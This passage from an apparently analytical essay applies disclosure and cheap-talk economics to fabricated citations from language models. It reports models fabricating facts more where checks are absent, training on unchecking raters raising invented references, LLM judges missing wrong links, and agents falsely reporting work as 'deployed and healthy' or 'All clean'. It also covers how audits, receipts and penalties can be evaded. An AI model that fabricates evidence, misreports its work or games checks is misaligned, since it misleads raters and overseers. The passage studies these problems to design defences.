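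An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same answers to experts and non-experts, letting only half of each group open the sources, and recording every source they open. Experts who still rejected bad citations without access would be relying on their knowledge. If only the people who opened sources rejected them, checking would be the explanation.

Expertise seems the more likely explanation, since most visitors to a public website lack the knowledge to recognise a misused paper. If so, developers can't get the same result just by showing links to ordinary raters.

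### Automatic judges that can't open a source

Developers often replace human raters with language models, so Hou and colleagues tested four open models on the same comparisons. The models were given the answers but had no way to look anything up. On SciArena, all four preferred diverse sources more strongly than the researchers did. Three also favoured longer answers, by 9 to 11 points per standard deviation, while the researchers showed no clear preference about length. The fourth, Skywork, a model trained specifically as a judge, didn't favour longer answers but penalised extra citations by 12.8 points. On ResearchQA, none of the four significantly penalised mismatched references, which the human annotators marked down heavily.

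Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair without changing the answer's text. Scrambling the words of the titles or changing the years made all four judges less likely to choose that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. The judges don't seem to have been checking whether the references were real, because wrong years in the past lowered an answer's chances more than years in the future, which are obviously impossible.

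When the researchers instead swapped the web addresses so that titles linked to the wrong papers, preference for the damaged answer fell by only 2 to 4 points. The drop was statistically significant for two judges. A person who clicked one of those links would have noticed the problem immediately.

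## How fabrication changes which model applies

The disclosure model assumes that senders can't fake proof, but language models can, so the usefulness of the disclosure model depends on how many fakes get past the rater. If a rater hardly notices links to the wrong papers, a fake citation works about as well as a real one.

### How many fakes it takes

Take the earlier rater, whose approval threshold is 0.75, in the case where 60 of every hundred answers are correct and only half of those have proof. That leaves 70 answers without proof, 30 correct and 40 wrong. Now suppose that a share $f$ of those 70 carry a fake that the rater can't distinguish from proof, and that correct and wrong answers carry fakes equally often. An answer with apparent evidence is then correct with probability

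$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{apparent evidence}) = \frac{0.3 + 0.3f}{0.3 + 0.7f}$$

| Share of unproven answers with fakes | Answers with apparent evidence, per 100 | Chance that such an answer is correct | Rater's points per 100 from approving them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1.00 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 0.82 | 12 |
| 1/3 | 53 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 0.69 | −15 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.60 | −60 |

Above $f = 1/3$, the rater does better by rejecting everything, including the 30 answers with real proof.

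At that point there are only 23 fakes for 30 real proofs, and 10 of the fakes accompany correct answers. If only wrong answers came with fakes, 10 fakes per hundred answers would be enough to lower the probability to 0.75.

In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) explain why even a little fabrication greatly weakens evidence. The strength of evidence is the chance of seeing it when a claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it when the claim is false. Here that is $(0.5 + 0.5f)/f$, where $f$ is the fabrication rate. As $f$ rises from 0 to 1, the numerator only doubles, from 0.5 to 1, while the denominator starts at zero, so the ratio falls from infinity to 3 at $f = 0.2$, 2 at $f = 1/3$ and 1 at $f = 1$. Better writing can't restore the evidence's strength, because it doesn't make fabrication rarer.

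### What happens when nobody checks

So far $f$ has been fixed, but senders can change how often they fabricate proof. Suppose approval is worth $G$ to a sender and the fabrication cost is $c < G$. Suppose also that nobody checks and that senders with real proof always attach it.

If the rater approved all apparent evidence, every sender without proof would fake, since $G$ is more than $c$. Apparent evidence would then be right only 60% of the time and the rater would stop approving it. But if the rater never approved it, nobody would pay to fake, all evidence would be real, and the rater should approve it after all. The only stable outcome is in between. If the rater approves apparent evidence with probability $a$, a sender without proof is indifferent about faking when

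$$aG = c, \quad\text{so}\quad a = c/G$$

and the rater is indifferent about approving when $f = 1/3$.

The share of fakes doesn't depend on the cost of faking, as long as that cost is below $G$. If the cost doubled but stayed below $G$, a third of unproven answers would still carry fakes, and the rater would approve apparent evidence twice as often. The rater would still score zero, compared with 30 when faking costs more than approval is worth. A fabrication cost just below $G$ therefore protects honest senders almost completely but doesn't help the rater.

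Easy fabrication hurts honest senders. If the fabrication cost $c$ is a tenth of the value of approval, the rater approves only 3 of the 30 answers with real proof. As $c$ approaches zero, so do approvals, which is the cheap-talk outcome for these answers. The evidence still raises the probability of correctness from 0.60 to 0.75, but never by enough for the rater to gain by acting on it.

Genuine recordings can lose credibility in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a world where 30% of recordings are fake and 90% of genuine ones carry a signature that a faker can't forge. An unsigned recording is then only 69% credible, even with a strong detector, partly because most genuine recordings are signed.

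When most answers are correct, fabrication hurts the rater but not honest senders. In the earlier case, where 90% of answers are correct and four fifths of those have proof, the rater scores 72 without fakes. If all the remaining answers carry fake proof, answers that appear to have proof are still correct 90% of the time, so the rater approves everything and scores 60, the same as with no evidence.

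The analysis so far assumes that raters are sceptical. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) cite evidence that financial analysts' overoptimistic recommendations deceive some investors, and some raters are presumably just as trusting. If a tenth of raters approve anything with a citation, senders without proof gain by faking one whenever it costs less than a tenth of $G$. They then all fake, the sceptical raters reject everything, and the trusting raters lose 60 points per hundred answers. Since a language model can write a citation with almost no effort, a few trusting raters may be enough to remove the balance at one third.

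### What economists have found about lying costs

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses a sender who can claim any of many levels of quality and for whom lying is more costly than telling the truth. The sender nearly always overstates. A client who knows that a builder writes "48 days" for a 40-day job can book 40, so overstatement needn't mislead anyone. But if the form stops at 100 days, the builders with the longest jobs may all write 100, and the client can't tell them apart. Kartik shows that some bunching at the top remains however costly lying is. In the rater example, the form has only two entries, evidence and no evidence, so fakers and honest senders bunch together immediately.

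Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, studies senders who, like the one here, want nearly the same thing whatever the truth is. With cheap talk, such a sender can be informative only if it is indifferent between its messages, and small private quirks in its preferences generally destroy that indifference. In one version, which Barton calls weakly verified disclosure, the sender presents pieces of evidence that each rule out a possibility. It can also fabricate evidence, but this leaves it slightly worse off than presenting real evidence, as might happen when checks are unreliable and rarely catch lies. Even this slight difference makes a large class of informative outcomes stable.

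The rater example works similarly. If faking takes no effort and never wins approval, nothing keeps the share of fakes at exactly one third. If it takes some effort, and slightly more for some senders than for others, the third of senders who find it easiest will fake and the rest won't. The share is then stable, but the rater still scores zero.

Other models give more hopeful results for small costs. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) distinguishes a lying cost, which grows as the report moves away from the literally correct one, from a deception cost, which grows as the receiver's belief moves away from what the sender knows. The two differ because language is imperfect. For instance, a job applicant's credentials may overstate or understate her ability, so a literally accurate CV can mislead and an exaggerated one can leave the right impression.

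The next table gives values calculated from their formulas for a deception cost of 1, a sender who knows the true quality, and credentials that contain as much noise as information.

| Lying cost | Average exaggeration, in standard deviations of true quality | Share of the variation in quality that the receiver learns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 99% |

A high lying cost keeps reports close to the credentials, including their noise, whereas a low one lets the sender correct for the noise, and the receiver subtracts the expected exaggeration. Raising the deception cost has the opposite effect to raising the lying cost, increasing both exaggeration and information. Bertomeu and Cheynel conclude that the most efficient policies penalise deception heavily and tolerate some lying.

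Checks on AI justifications mostly impose lying costs. An exact-match search, for example, penalises a misplaced word in a quotation but not a misleading omission.

The table's last row seems to contradict the rater example, where the outcome gets worse as the cost falls. In *Private Languages*, Bertomeu (2026) finds a pattern similar to the table's in another model, where tiny positive costs can bring communication close to full revelation but a cost of exactly zero returns it to cheap talk. These results depend on senders having room to exaggerate, which lets reports spread out until the noise is small compared with the differences between senders. A citation leaves no such room, because a fake looks exactly like a real one and an honest sender can't attach a "bigger" citation. Near-perfect communication is also so costly to senders that, Bertomeu and Cheynel note, they would probably refuse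 to communicate if they could. An honest sender facing fake citations would do better to switch to evidence that is harder to fake, such as a test the rater can run.

A track record can only partly discipline a sender. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) studies a patient sender who advises one receiver after another. Each receiver can see the earlier advice and whether it was true, but doesn't know how costly the sender finds lying. Suppose approval is worth 1 to the sender, approving is the right choice 30% of the time, and a receiver loses as much from a mistaken approval as they gain from a correct one. A sender whose lying cost is public can earn at most 0.30 per round, the same as by always telling the truth. If its lying cost is really 0.1 but receivers think it might be 0.8, it can earn up to 0.53 under Pei's formula. Senders with little reluctance to lie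 can therefore profit when receivers think they might be more honest. Most raters have even less protection than Pei's receivers, because they never learn which past answers were correct.

### Language models under three sets of rules

Mahmud and colleagues tested how language models behave when they can fabricate. Their game, MixTalk, has used-car and job-application versions as well as the insurance one described earlier. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts, each scored from 0 to 4, and tools can check half of them, sometimes unreliably. The sender chooses which facts to report and adds a short persuasive statement. Each reported fact reduces its payoff, and it loses the whole reward for persuasion in that round if a reliable tool contradicts any of its claims. The receiver then estimates the score of every fact, including those the sender left out.

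The researchers also had one pair, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver, play under two other sets of rules.

| Rules | What the receiver can verify | What the sender did | Receiver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Nothing | Fabricated and exaggerated much more | Lowest |
| MixTalk | A few of the checkable facts | Made some false claims | In between |
| Disclosure | Everything the sender reports | Rarely fabricated, but left out unfavourable facts | Highest |

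Theory predicts this pattern, including the switch from lying to omission. As claims became less credible, the receiver also doubted more of the true ones. The comparison can't show how much of the change came from the checks, because the cheap-talk version also made claims free. It also covers only one pair of models, and newer models have since overtaken both.

Senders differed considerably in the main tournament, which had five models. GPT-4.1 mini received the same instructions as the others but made essentially no false claims. It left out about half of the facts, weighted by importance. In the smaller games it earned 0.47 per round, compared with 0.53 for Kimi K2 Thinking, which fabricated and exaggerated heavily, and 0.43 for Gemini 3 Flash, which also fabricated. In the larger games, receivers caught Kimi's fabrications more often and Grok overtook it. Fabrication sometimes helped,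 but a sender could get a decent score without it, and fabricating didn't guarantee one.

Mahmud and colleagues told the sender to maximise its payoff and be persuasive. Their results show that language models can adjust how much they fabricate according to how likely a check is, but not that a model does this when someone simply asks it for a reference.

### Whether invented references are errors or strategy

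A model that writes a reference from memory and gets it wrong has usually just made an error, so it may seem odd to describe the model as a sender weighing the drawbacks of a fake against the benefits of approval.

But the equilibrium requires only that fakes become more common when they win approval and less common when they don't, which can happen without a plan. Random errors don't respond to approval in this way. If a fifth of unproven answers carried an invented reference regardless of what raters did, the fakes would dilute the evidence by a constant amount, and raters could learn that apparent evidence is right 82% of the time and continue to approve it.

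Training can turn the first kind of problem into the second. Suppose a model at first attaches an invented reference to 10% of its unproven answers, purely by mistake, and raters who don't check prefer the version with a reference 60% of the time. Shapira and colleagues' formula for ideal training predicts that the share of unproven answers with an invented reference rises to 14% at $\beta = 1$ and 46% at $\beta = 5$, where $\beta$ is how strongly training favors what raters prefer. Apparent evidence was right 89% of the time before training and is right 70% of the time at $\beta = 5$. The share at $\beta = 5$ is also well above one third, because these raters never became suspicious.

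Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word, because developers train language models to produce convincing text. This seems right about training on raters' approval. However, a model that has only learned to predict text will also invent plausible references, before any rater has seen its work. Those inventions are errors in the sense used here, and only later training could make them more common.

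Commercial pressure may push in the same direction. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that as more people use AI, developers gain more from cues of trustworthiness, such as fluency and confidence, than from output that is easy to verify. This argument is theoretical, and a developer whose customers check the output would have the opposite incentive.

Most of the evidence on invented references fits both explanations. Models invent recent papers more often than classics, but recent papers are harder for a model to remember, and fake ones are harder for a rater to spot. Models with search tools invent far fewer references, as expected if their earlier mistakes came from a lack of information. But a model trained on approval would also stop inventing papers if it could link to real, irrelevant ones instead. Search Arena users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as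 much as relevant ones. Even the evidence from the model that learned to make up quotations about stories is ambiguous, because the model had seen too little of each story to quote the right passage.

An experiment could test whether invented references are random errors or a result of training for raters' approval. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same questions with the same search tools. The raters for one copy would open every source, and the raters for the other would open none. During training, the researchers would regularly ask both copies to support claims for which no source exists, and count how often each invented one. If invented references were random errors, the count would not depend on whether raters opened the sources. If approval drives them, the count should rise for the copy whose raters never look. A fall in the other copy would be weaker evidence,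 since its training might have taught it to search better.

Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend that scientists make a similar count of how often a method produces a convincing result when there is nothing to find. Without such an experiment, the most likely explanation is that most invented references start as errors and that raters' habits affect how many remain after training.

### Fakes as cover for silence

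Fabrication can also change the behaviour of senders who never fabricate. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, a paper Bertomeu has presented, analyses firms that can publish a forecast or keep quiet. Investors who read the news themselves sometimes miss a forecast, while those who rely on AI never do. But when a firm has kept quiet, the AI sometimes reports a forecast that doesn't exist.

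When AI invents forecasts, firms that disclose nothing benefit in two ways. Investors may mistake them for firms with good news, and because investors know that some forecasts are invented, they also give less credit to real ones. Firms therefore disclose less as investors rely more on AI. This happens without a dishonest sender, because the invented forecasts are random and come from the investors' own software.

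The rater example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the rater scores each answer by its chance of being correct. Without fakes, an answer with proof scores 1 and an answer without it scores 0.43, so attaching proof gains a sender 0.57. Now suppose that a fifth of the answers submitted without proof acquire a fake by accident. Real proof then scores only 0.82. A sender who leaves it out expects

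$$0.2 \times 0.82 + 0.8 \times 0.43 \approx 0.51$$

so attaching proof now gains only 0.31. If finding and attaching it costs the sender 0.4, honest senders will stop bothering.

The paper tests the prediction using the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It compares firms whose financial analysts had technical backgrounds, and so were more likely to use AI, with other firms. After the release, the first group reduced its forecasts by 19.8% of the average rate. Analysts also reacted less to the forecasts those firms did issue. In 10,000 queries about listed firms, ChatGPT 3.5 often reported forecasts that didn't exist or missed real ones, and it made more of these errors about firms that had not issued forecasts.

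The 19.8% is only suggestive evidence for the theory, because technical analysts may follow firms that differ in other ways, and AI may have made those firms' business harder to predict. If the theory is right, invented citations also do less visible harm by discouraging people from attaching real evidence, since readers no longer give it much credit.

### When cheaper signals help the rater

Making impressive messages easier to write can leave the reader better or worse off. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, studied job applications and business pitches, which impress employers and investors partly because experts find them easier to write. An AI writing tool improves everyone's text, but in their model the effect on the reader depends on whose text improves most. If novices gain at least as much as experts, the two groups' texts tend to look alike.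 If experts gain much more, the texts differ more and the reader can identify experts more easily.

AI makes readers' judgments more accurate only if it helps experts more than non-experts by a large enough margin, because some people also benefit more than others for reasons unrelated to expertise, which adds noise. With the parameters that Cowgill and colleagues use for illustration, the correlation between expertise and the benefit from AI has to exceed about 0.44 for accuracy to improve.

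In one experiment, 343 people wrote pitches in a field they had worked in and in one they hadn't. They wrote each pitch alone first, and could then rewrite it with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing judged whether the writers were experts, and knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT. These readers rated the ChatGPT pitches about 4% higher on average, but the quality of those pitches varied less. The readers put the average chance that a writer was an expert at 45% with or without ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, though, they were less sure who the experts were, and they were willing to pay more for a background check or market research.

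Cowgill and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 4–9%, based on the percentage change in two measures of error. The plain average of the squared errors rose by only 0.003, which could be due to chance. The pitches also weren't very useful even without ChatGPT. Half of them came from experts, so a reader who gave every pitch a 50% chance of being an expert's would have had an average squared error of 0.25. Readers in the experiment averaged about 0.30 without ChatGPT, because they could tell experts from novices only slightly better than chance and were too confident in their guesses. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the direction of the effect than about how much a good signal would lose.

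The opposite effect appeared among authors from non-English-speaking countries. ChatGPT helped experts considerably more than novices, and readers judged these authors more accurately when the authors could use it. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts can steer ChatGPT better because they know their industry's English terms, even if their general English is weak.

Fake evidence could have a similar benefit if it accompanied correct answers more often than wrong ones. In the rater example, suppose that every correct answer without proof comes with fake evidence, but only a fifth of wrong answers do. Apparent evidence then accompanies 60 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, so the rater scores $60 - 3 \times 8 = 36$, more than the 30 points available with no fakes. A model might produce this pattern if plausible references were easier to write for true claims than for false ones. Training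 on approval would probably gradually remove this pattern, since it rewards successful fakes on wrong answers just as much as on correct ones.

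## Audits, penalties and machine checks

Faking evidence stops paying when checks expose enough fakes and each exposed fake costs the sender enough. Suppose again that approval is worth $G$ to the sender and that a fake costs $c$ to produce. A check exposes the fake with probability $q$, and the sender then loses approval and also pays a penalty $L$. Faking pays as long as

$$(1-q)G - qL - c > 0$$

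For a language model, $c$ is close to zero, so the penalty has to exceed $G(1-q)/q$ to deter fakes. For example, if $q$ is 0.0977, the share of cited answers for which people in Ding and colleagues' experiment looked at a citation's address, the penalty has to be more than about 9.2 times the value of approval. In a training run, a developer could award 1 point for an approved answer and deduct 10 for an exposed fake.

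If the rater's only penalty is to withhold approval, $L$ is zero. A sender without evidence then has an incentive to fake it at any $q$ below 1, because it had no approval to lose.

### What an audit has to catch

The probability $q$ is the chance that someone checks multiplied by the chance that the check exposes the fake. Looking at a link's address may reveal that it leads to an unrelated site, but rarely that it leads to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. If people look at 9.77% of citations and catch half of the fakes they look at, $q$ is 0.049 and the penalty has to exceed 19 times $G$. If they catch one in five, it has to exceed 50 times $G$. An audit that opened half of all sources and never missed a fake would need a penalty only slightly above $G$. But at ten minutes per answer, carefully auditing a tenth of 10,000 answers takes about 167 hours.

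These penalties deter a sender that knows its evidence is fake. Many invented references probably start as errors, so suppose instead that the model has a reference in mind that is genuine with probability $r$. Including it is worth

$$G - (1-r)\,q\,(G+L)$$

With $q = 0.0977$ and $L = 9.2G$, this comes to about $rG$, so the model gains by including even a reference that is 10% likely to exist. The earlier rater wants that likelihood to be at least 75%. For the model to apply the same threshold, $q(G+L)$ must equal $4G$, which requires a penalty of about $40G$. The model must also be able to tell its good references from its bad ones.

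Economists call this problem costly state verification. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers two people who share a risk, such as an insurer and a policyholder. Only the policyholder knows the loss unless someone pays for an inspection. If the contract must either always or never inspect a given report, the best contract requires an inspection only when the policyholder files a claim, since nobody gains by hiding a loss. A developer could likewise skip checking answers that come with an admission of no evidence, as long as the admission brings no reward.

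Townsend then shows that random inspections can do better. A false claimant who is inspected loses so much that the threat still works when some claims go uninspected, and each skipped inspection saves money. If the punishment were severe enough, the chance of an inspection could approach zero. The inequality above implies the same, since a 1% chance of exposure deters fakes if the penalty exceeds 99 times $G$. But Townsend assumes that an inspection always reveals the truth. If checks sometimes flag genuine evidence as fake, honest senders also face a penalty of that size.

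Auditors can spend less by choosing which facts to check. Mahmud and colleagues told one receiver, Grok 4.1 Fast, which facts the most successful receivers in their game had checked and how much those receivers had spent on checks. Grok then spent 18.7% less on checks in the larger games and judged the sender's facts about as accurately as before.

### Checking one claim out of several

A rater may have time to check only one of the several claims an answer depends on. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener in this position whose only way to punish a lie is to refuse the request. In one of their examples, a job applicant claims to have done well in two previous jobs. The employer wants only people who did well in both, but has time to interview just one former employer.

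Three applicants can all make the same claim, even though one did well in both jobs, one only in the first and one only in the second. If the employer checks one job, the applicant who did well only in that job gets hired. If the employer rejects everyone who makes the claim without checking, the good applicant is turned down too. So under any rule, the probabilities of a mistake about these three people add up to at least one. Tossing a coin to decide which job to check gives each weak applicant a 50% chance of being hired.

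With two facts to check, the best rule makes a mistake in at most a third of cases. If a share $\delta$ of requests deserve approval, refusing them all is wrong in $\delta$ of cases, and checking one fact at random is wrong in at most $(1-\delta)/2$ of cases. The smaller of these can't exceed one third.

A third can still be too much for the rater in the running example. Suppose 60% of answers are correct, every answer depends on two claims, and each wrong answer has one false claim. If the rater checks one claim at random, the rater approves all 60 correct answers per hundred and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, for a score of $60 - 3 \times 20 = 0$. Checking both claims would score 60. A penalty helps more as the number of claims grows. If one of an answer's five claims is false, a single random check exposes it with probability 0.2, and a penalty above four times $G$ deters it.

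Letting the speaker choose which fact to show can work better than checking one at random. Suppose two facts each have a value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the listener should accept if they add up to at least 1. Checking one at random gives the wrong verdict a quarter of the time. If the listener instead accepts whenever the speaker can show one fact worth at least two thirds, the error rate falls to a sixth, because one very high value is good evidence about the total. But many justifications fail if any step is false, and a model that could choose the step for inspection would choose a sound one. The rater should therefore choose which step to check, after the model has committed to all of them.

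Checking the same step every time could also go wrong in training. In the hiring example, an employer who always checks the first job makes no more mistakes in total than one who tosses a coin to choose which job to check, because the applicants' histories are fixed. But a model in training would learn to get the checked step right.

### References that software inserts

Developers can also stop the model from writing the evidence, as they already do with some quotations. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) does this for computer science references. The model searches DBLP, a database of more than 6 million publications, and picks a record. Software then fetches the record and writes it to a file without passing the text through the model.

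Szeider gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents 104 vague descriptions of papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and repeated the experiment three times. The table shows the average results.

| Outcome | Web search only | Database search, model writes the reference | Database search, software inserts the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper, every detail correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
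| Right paper, details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Right paper, details false | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search, the agents sometimes changed an unfamiliar name to a more common one or made up page numbers. Access to the database stopped this, even when the model wrote the references itself. Letting software insert the references improved them further because the records were complete. So the experiment is strong evidence for giving a model a good database, but weaker evidence that models introduce false details when they copy references.

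Having software insert the references guarantees that they are genuine, but the model still chooses each paper and writes the sentence that cites it. The wrong papers (15.7%) would all pass an existence check. Szeider blames these errors on vague descriptions, which a person using the system could clarify. The method also needs a database that covers the field, and no such database exists for many news stories, web pages and older books.

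### Logs that the model can't write

The same approach works for claims about actions. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs an agent's tools signs a receipt for each call, using a secret key that the model cannot access. The receipt records the tool, the time, the number of results and a digital fingerprint of the input and output. If an email search returned three messages and the model reports five, a program can detect the mismatch by checking the receipt.

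Basu inserted errors into correct responses and found that the system detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. Each response took less than 15 milliseconds to check. When an agent used tools outside the system's control, the system fetched the cited web addresses again and detected 78.4% of the invented ones. Inserted errors are probably easier to detect than a model's own, which may be vaguer.

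In Maxwell's (2026) tests, keeping an accurate log was easier than checking a model's prose against it. *Epistemic Guard* describes a separate program, placed between the agent and its tools, that creates a receipt showing whether each call succeeded, failed, crashed or never ran. The program correctly recorded all 40 calls in a test with deliberate faults and rejected all 200 receipts that Maxwell had altered. A small language model then looked for claims of completed actions in the agent's replies, and the program matched them to the receipts. In 60 live sessions, this caught 25 of 26 replies with unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 sound ones.

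Maxwell's log also fails if the agent has another way to act, such as direct command-line access, or if a tool falsely reports success. Signatures from AI companies are also of limited use to an outside rater. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that two of four vendors, Anthropic and Google, sign parts of a model's reasoning or tool use. The company's own service can use the signature to confirm that nobody altered the record, but an outsider can't use it to verify where the record came from.

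### Genuine logs of the wrong test

A receipt links a command to its output, but it doesn't show that the output supports the model's conclusion. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that uploaded a repair and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but it had tested the previous version because the new one hadn't started. Another agent ran a code checker, kept only the line of output showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and reported "All clean". That line can appear even when the checker has found problems, and a later run found a formatting error.

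A better log would prevent some of these mistakes. It could store a fingerprint of the tested code to compare with the delivered code, and keep the full output instead of the lines the agent selected. But it couldn't show that the agent had picked the right test. Even a perfect log for the bank's patch would show a passing test, although the test checked for the wrong balance.

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that looks for such gaps by using GPT-6 Astra and a list of common reporting errors to compare each claim in a report with the log. In a sample of real reports, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model, given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were right. These figures depend on the researchers' own labels, which they acknowledge may contain some of the same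 errors as the program's verdicts.

### Programs that look up references

Several programs check whether a document's references exist by searching for each one in databases. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five of them on 104 references from three documents. People had already established that 33 of the references were invented or seriously wrong.

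A tool that mistakenly flags genuine references is a poor basis for penalties. Suppose a developer penalises every reference the tool flags and sets the penalty just high enough to deter senders from submitting references they know are fake. If the tool flags a share $d$ of fake references and a share $e$ of genuine ones, an honest sender expects to keep a fraction $1 - e/d$ of the value of approval. This fraction doesn't depend on how often the developer runs the tool, because rarer checks require a proportionally larger penalty.

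| Tool | Bad references flagged, of 33 | Real references flagged, of 71 | Value of approval an honest sender keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 48% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 49% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 55% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | Less than nothing |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 48% |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference, but it flagged 68, and a person would have to look them all up to find the 32 that were bad. False alarms make up a much larger share of the flags when fakes are rare. If 4 references in 1,000 are invented, roughly the rate on arXiv in 2025, RefChecker would flag about 505 real references along with the 4 fakes. Badalova and Mayr attribute many errors to problems reading references from PDF files and to gaps in the databases, so error rates would probably be lower for references that a model supplies in a standard format.

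In other tests, too, a pass was more reliable than a flag. Naser used a model with web search to review a sample of verdicts from a program that used three databases. The 75 references the program had confirmed were all real, but so were 8 of the 75 it had called hallucinated. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports on a tool that uses a single database. When tested on known fabrications, the tool labelled 66 as likely hallucinated and 28 as partial matches, and missed six. A developer could let passes stand and have a person review every flag before penalising anyone.

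### Programs that judge support

Other programs open the source and check whether it supports the sentence that cites it. This mainly checks content. The rater usually has to judge whether the sentence is relevant to the answer.

The programs do best when the citation points to a particular page. *AtomCite* (2026) describes one that looks at an image of the cited page. It detected 97.3–98.6% of the errors that human reviewers had confirmed, and all the errors it missed involved partial support. A version that read only the page's text caught nearly every error, but it also flagged almost half of the claims that the page did support. The text-only version had looked better when scored against the original automatic labels, because many of its false alarms matched mistakes in those labels.

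Results are weaker for whole papers. *RefVerifier* (2026) reports 71% agreement on verdicts for real manuscripts, with a median running time of 11 minutes. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) suggests that this is partly because a citing sentence often contains several claims, including some that the source was never meant to support. For example, "aspirin is cheap and lowers the risk of a stroke" may cite a trial that reports nothing about price. A person knows to check only the claim about strokes, but a program may mark the citation as unsupported. The proposed remedy is to rewrite the claim first so that it covers only what the source should show.

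Different programs also flag different citations. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) ran three of them on the same 300 citations. The published rates imply that AttrScore flagged about 13 and GPT-4o about 20, but that both flagged only about 5 of the same citations. Their verdicts matched on 92% of the citations because both programs passed nearly everything. The developer's choice of program would therefore heavily affect which citations a model loses points for, and training could teach the model to pass that program's checks without making its citations more accurate.

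### Where overstatement can move

Penalties apply only to claims that somebody can check. For any other claim $q$ is zero, so the inequality predicts that a sender will overstate whenever this wins approval and the approval outweighs any other disadvantage of overstating. A model could also avoid penalties by dropping its citations, or by replacing "the trial found a 12% reduction" with "research suggests a benefit".

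Mahmud and colleagues also measured how much senders misstated checkable and uncheckable facts. Senders could lose their reward for a false claim only if the fact was checkable. The misstatement scores below are from the smaller games and weight each fact by its importance to the sender.

| Sender | Misstatement of checkable facts | Misstatement of uncheckable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.20 | 0.38 |
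| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Three of the five senders misstated uncheckable facts more than checkable ones. This fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that penalties shifted misstatements from checkable facts to uncheckable ones, since the two groups of facts may have differed in importance. To show that, researchers would have to change only the penalty for checkable claims and see whether the uncheckable ones became more exaggerated. The game also didn't train the models, so it can't show what they would learn from repeated penalties.

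Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding an agent only for avoiding false claims encourages it to say less. One agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places but had not finished the work for one button. A good correction would keep the other places and mention the unfinished button. Deleting the whole claim would also avoid the penalty, but the reader would learn less. They propose testing graders on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should get the same credit for the work, but only the accurate one should get full credit for reporting. They haven't tested whether training on such scores helps, and they warn that a model might learn to evade an imperfect detector.

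A reward for admitting a gap should make vagueness and fakes less attractive. If an honest "I found no source" earns $R$, faking pays only when

$$(1-q)G - qL - c > R$$

If $q = 0.0977$ and there is no fabrication cost, setting $R$ to half the value of approval lowers the penalty needed to deter known fakes from $9.2G$ to $4.1G$. But the reward also gives a model a reason to stop searching early. If finding a source takes effort worth more than $G - R$, the model does better to report that there isn't one. Auditors then have to check admissions too, which Townsend's reasoning would otherwise have made unnecessary.

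The measurements so far come from changing prompts, not rewards. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve open models at different stages of training. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in models that had been through later training, but not in those that had only learned to predict text, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. Requiring a source for every answer could therefore produce more fakes if nobody checks them, although Naboulsi notes that simple obedience to the request could explain the result. Telling these models that they could decline had almost no effect. Naboulsi contrasts this with Ren and colleagues (2026), whose more elaborate prompts raised the share of problems that newer models declined from 0% to 27.3%.

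Developers could also remove the reward for claims that nobody can check by using software to delete sentences such as "I am confident that this fix is correct" before a rater sees the answer. The software would have to keep admissions of doubt, which help the rater. This wouldn't stop a model from choosing a claim that is easier to prove, and no one appears to have measured how much overstatement it would prevent.
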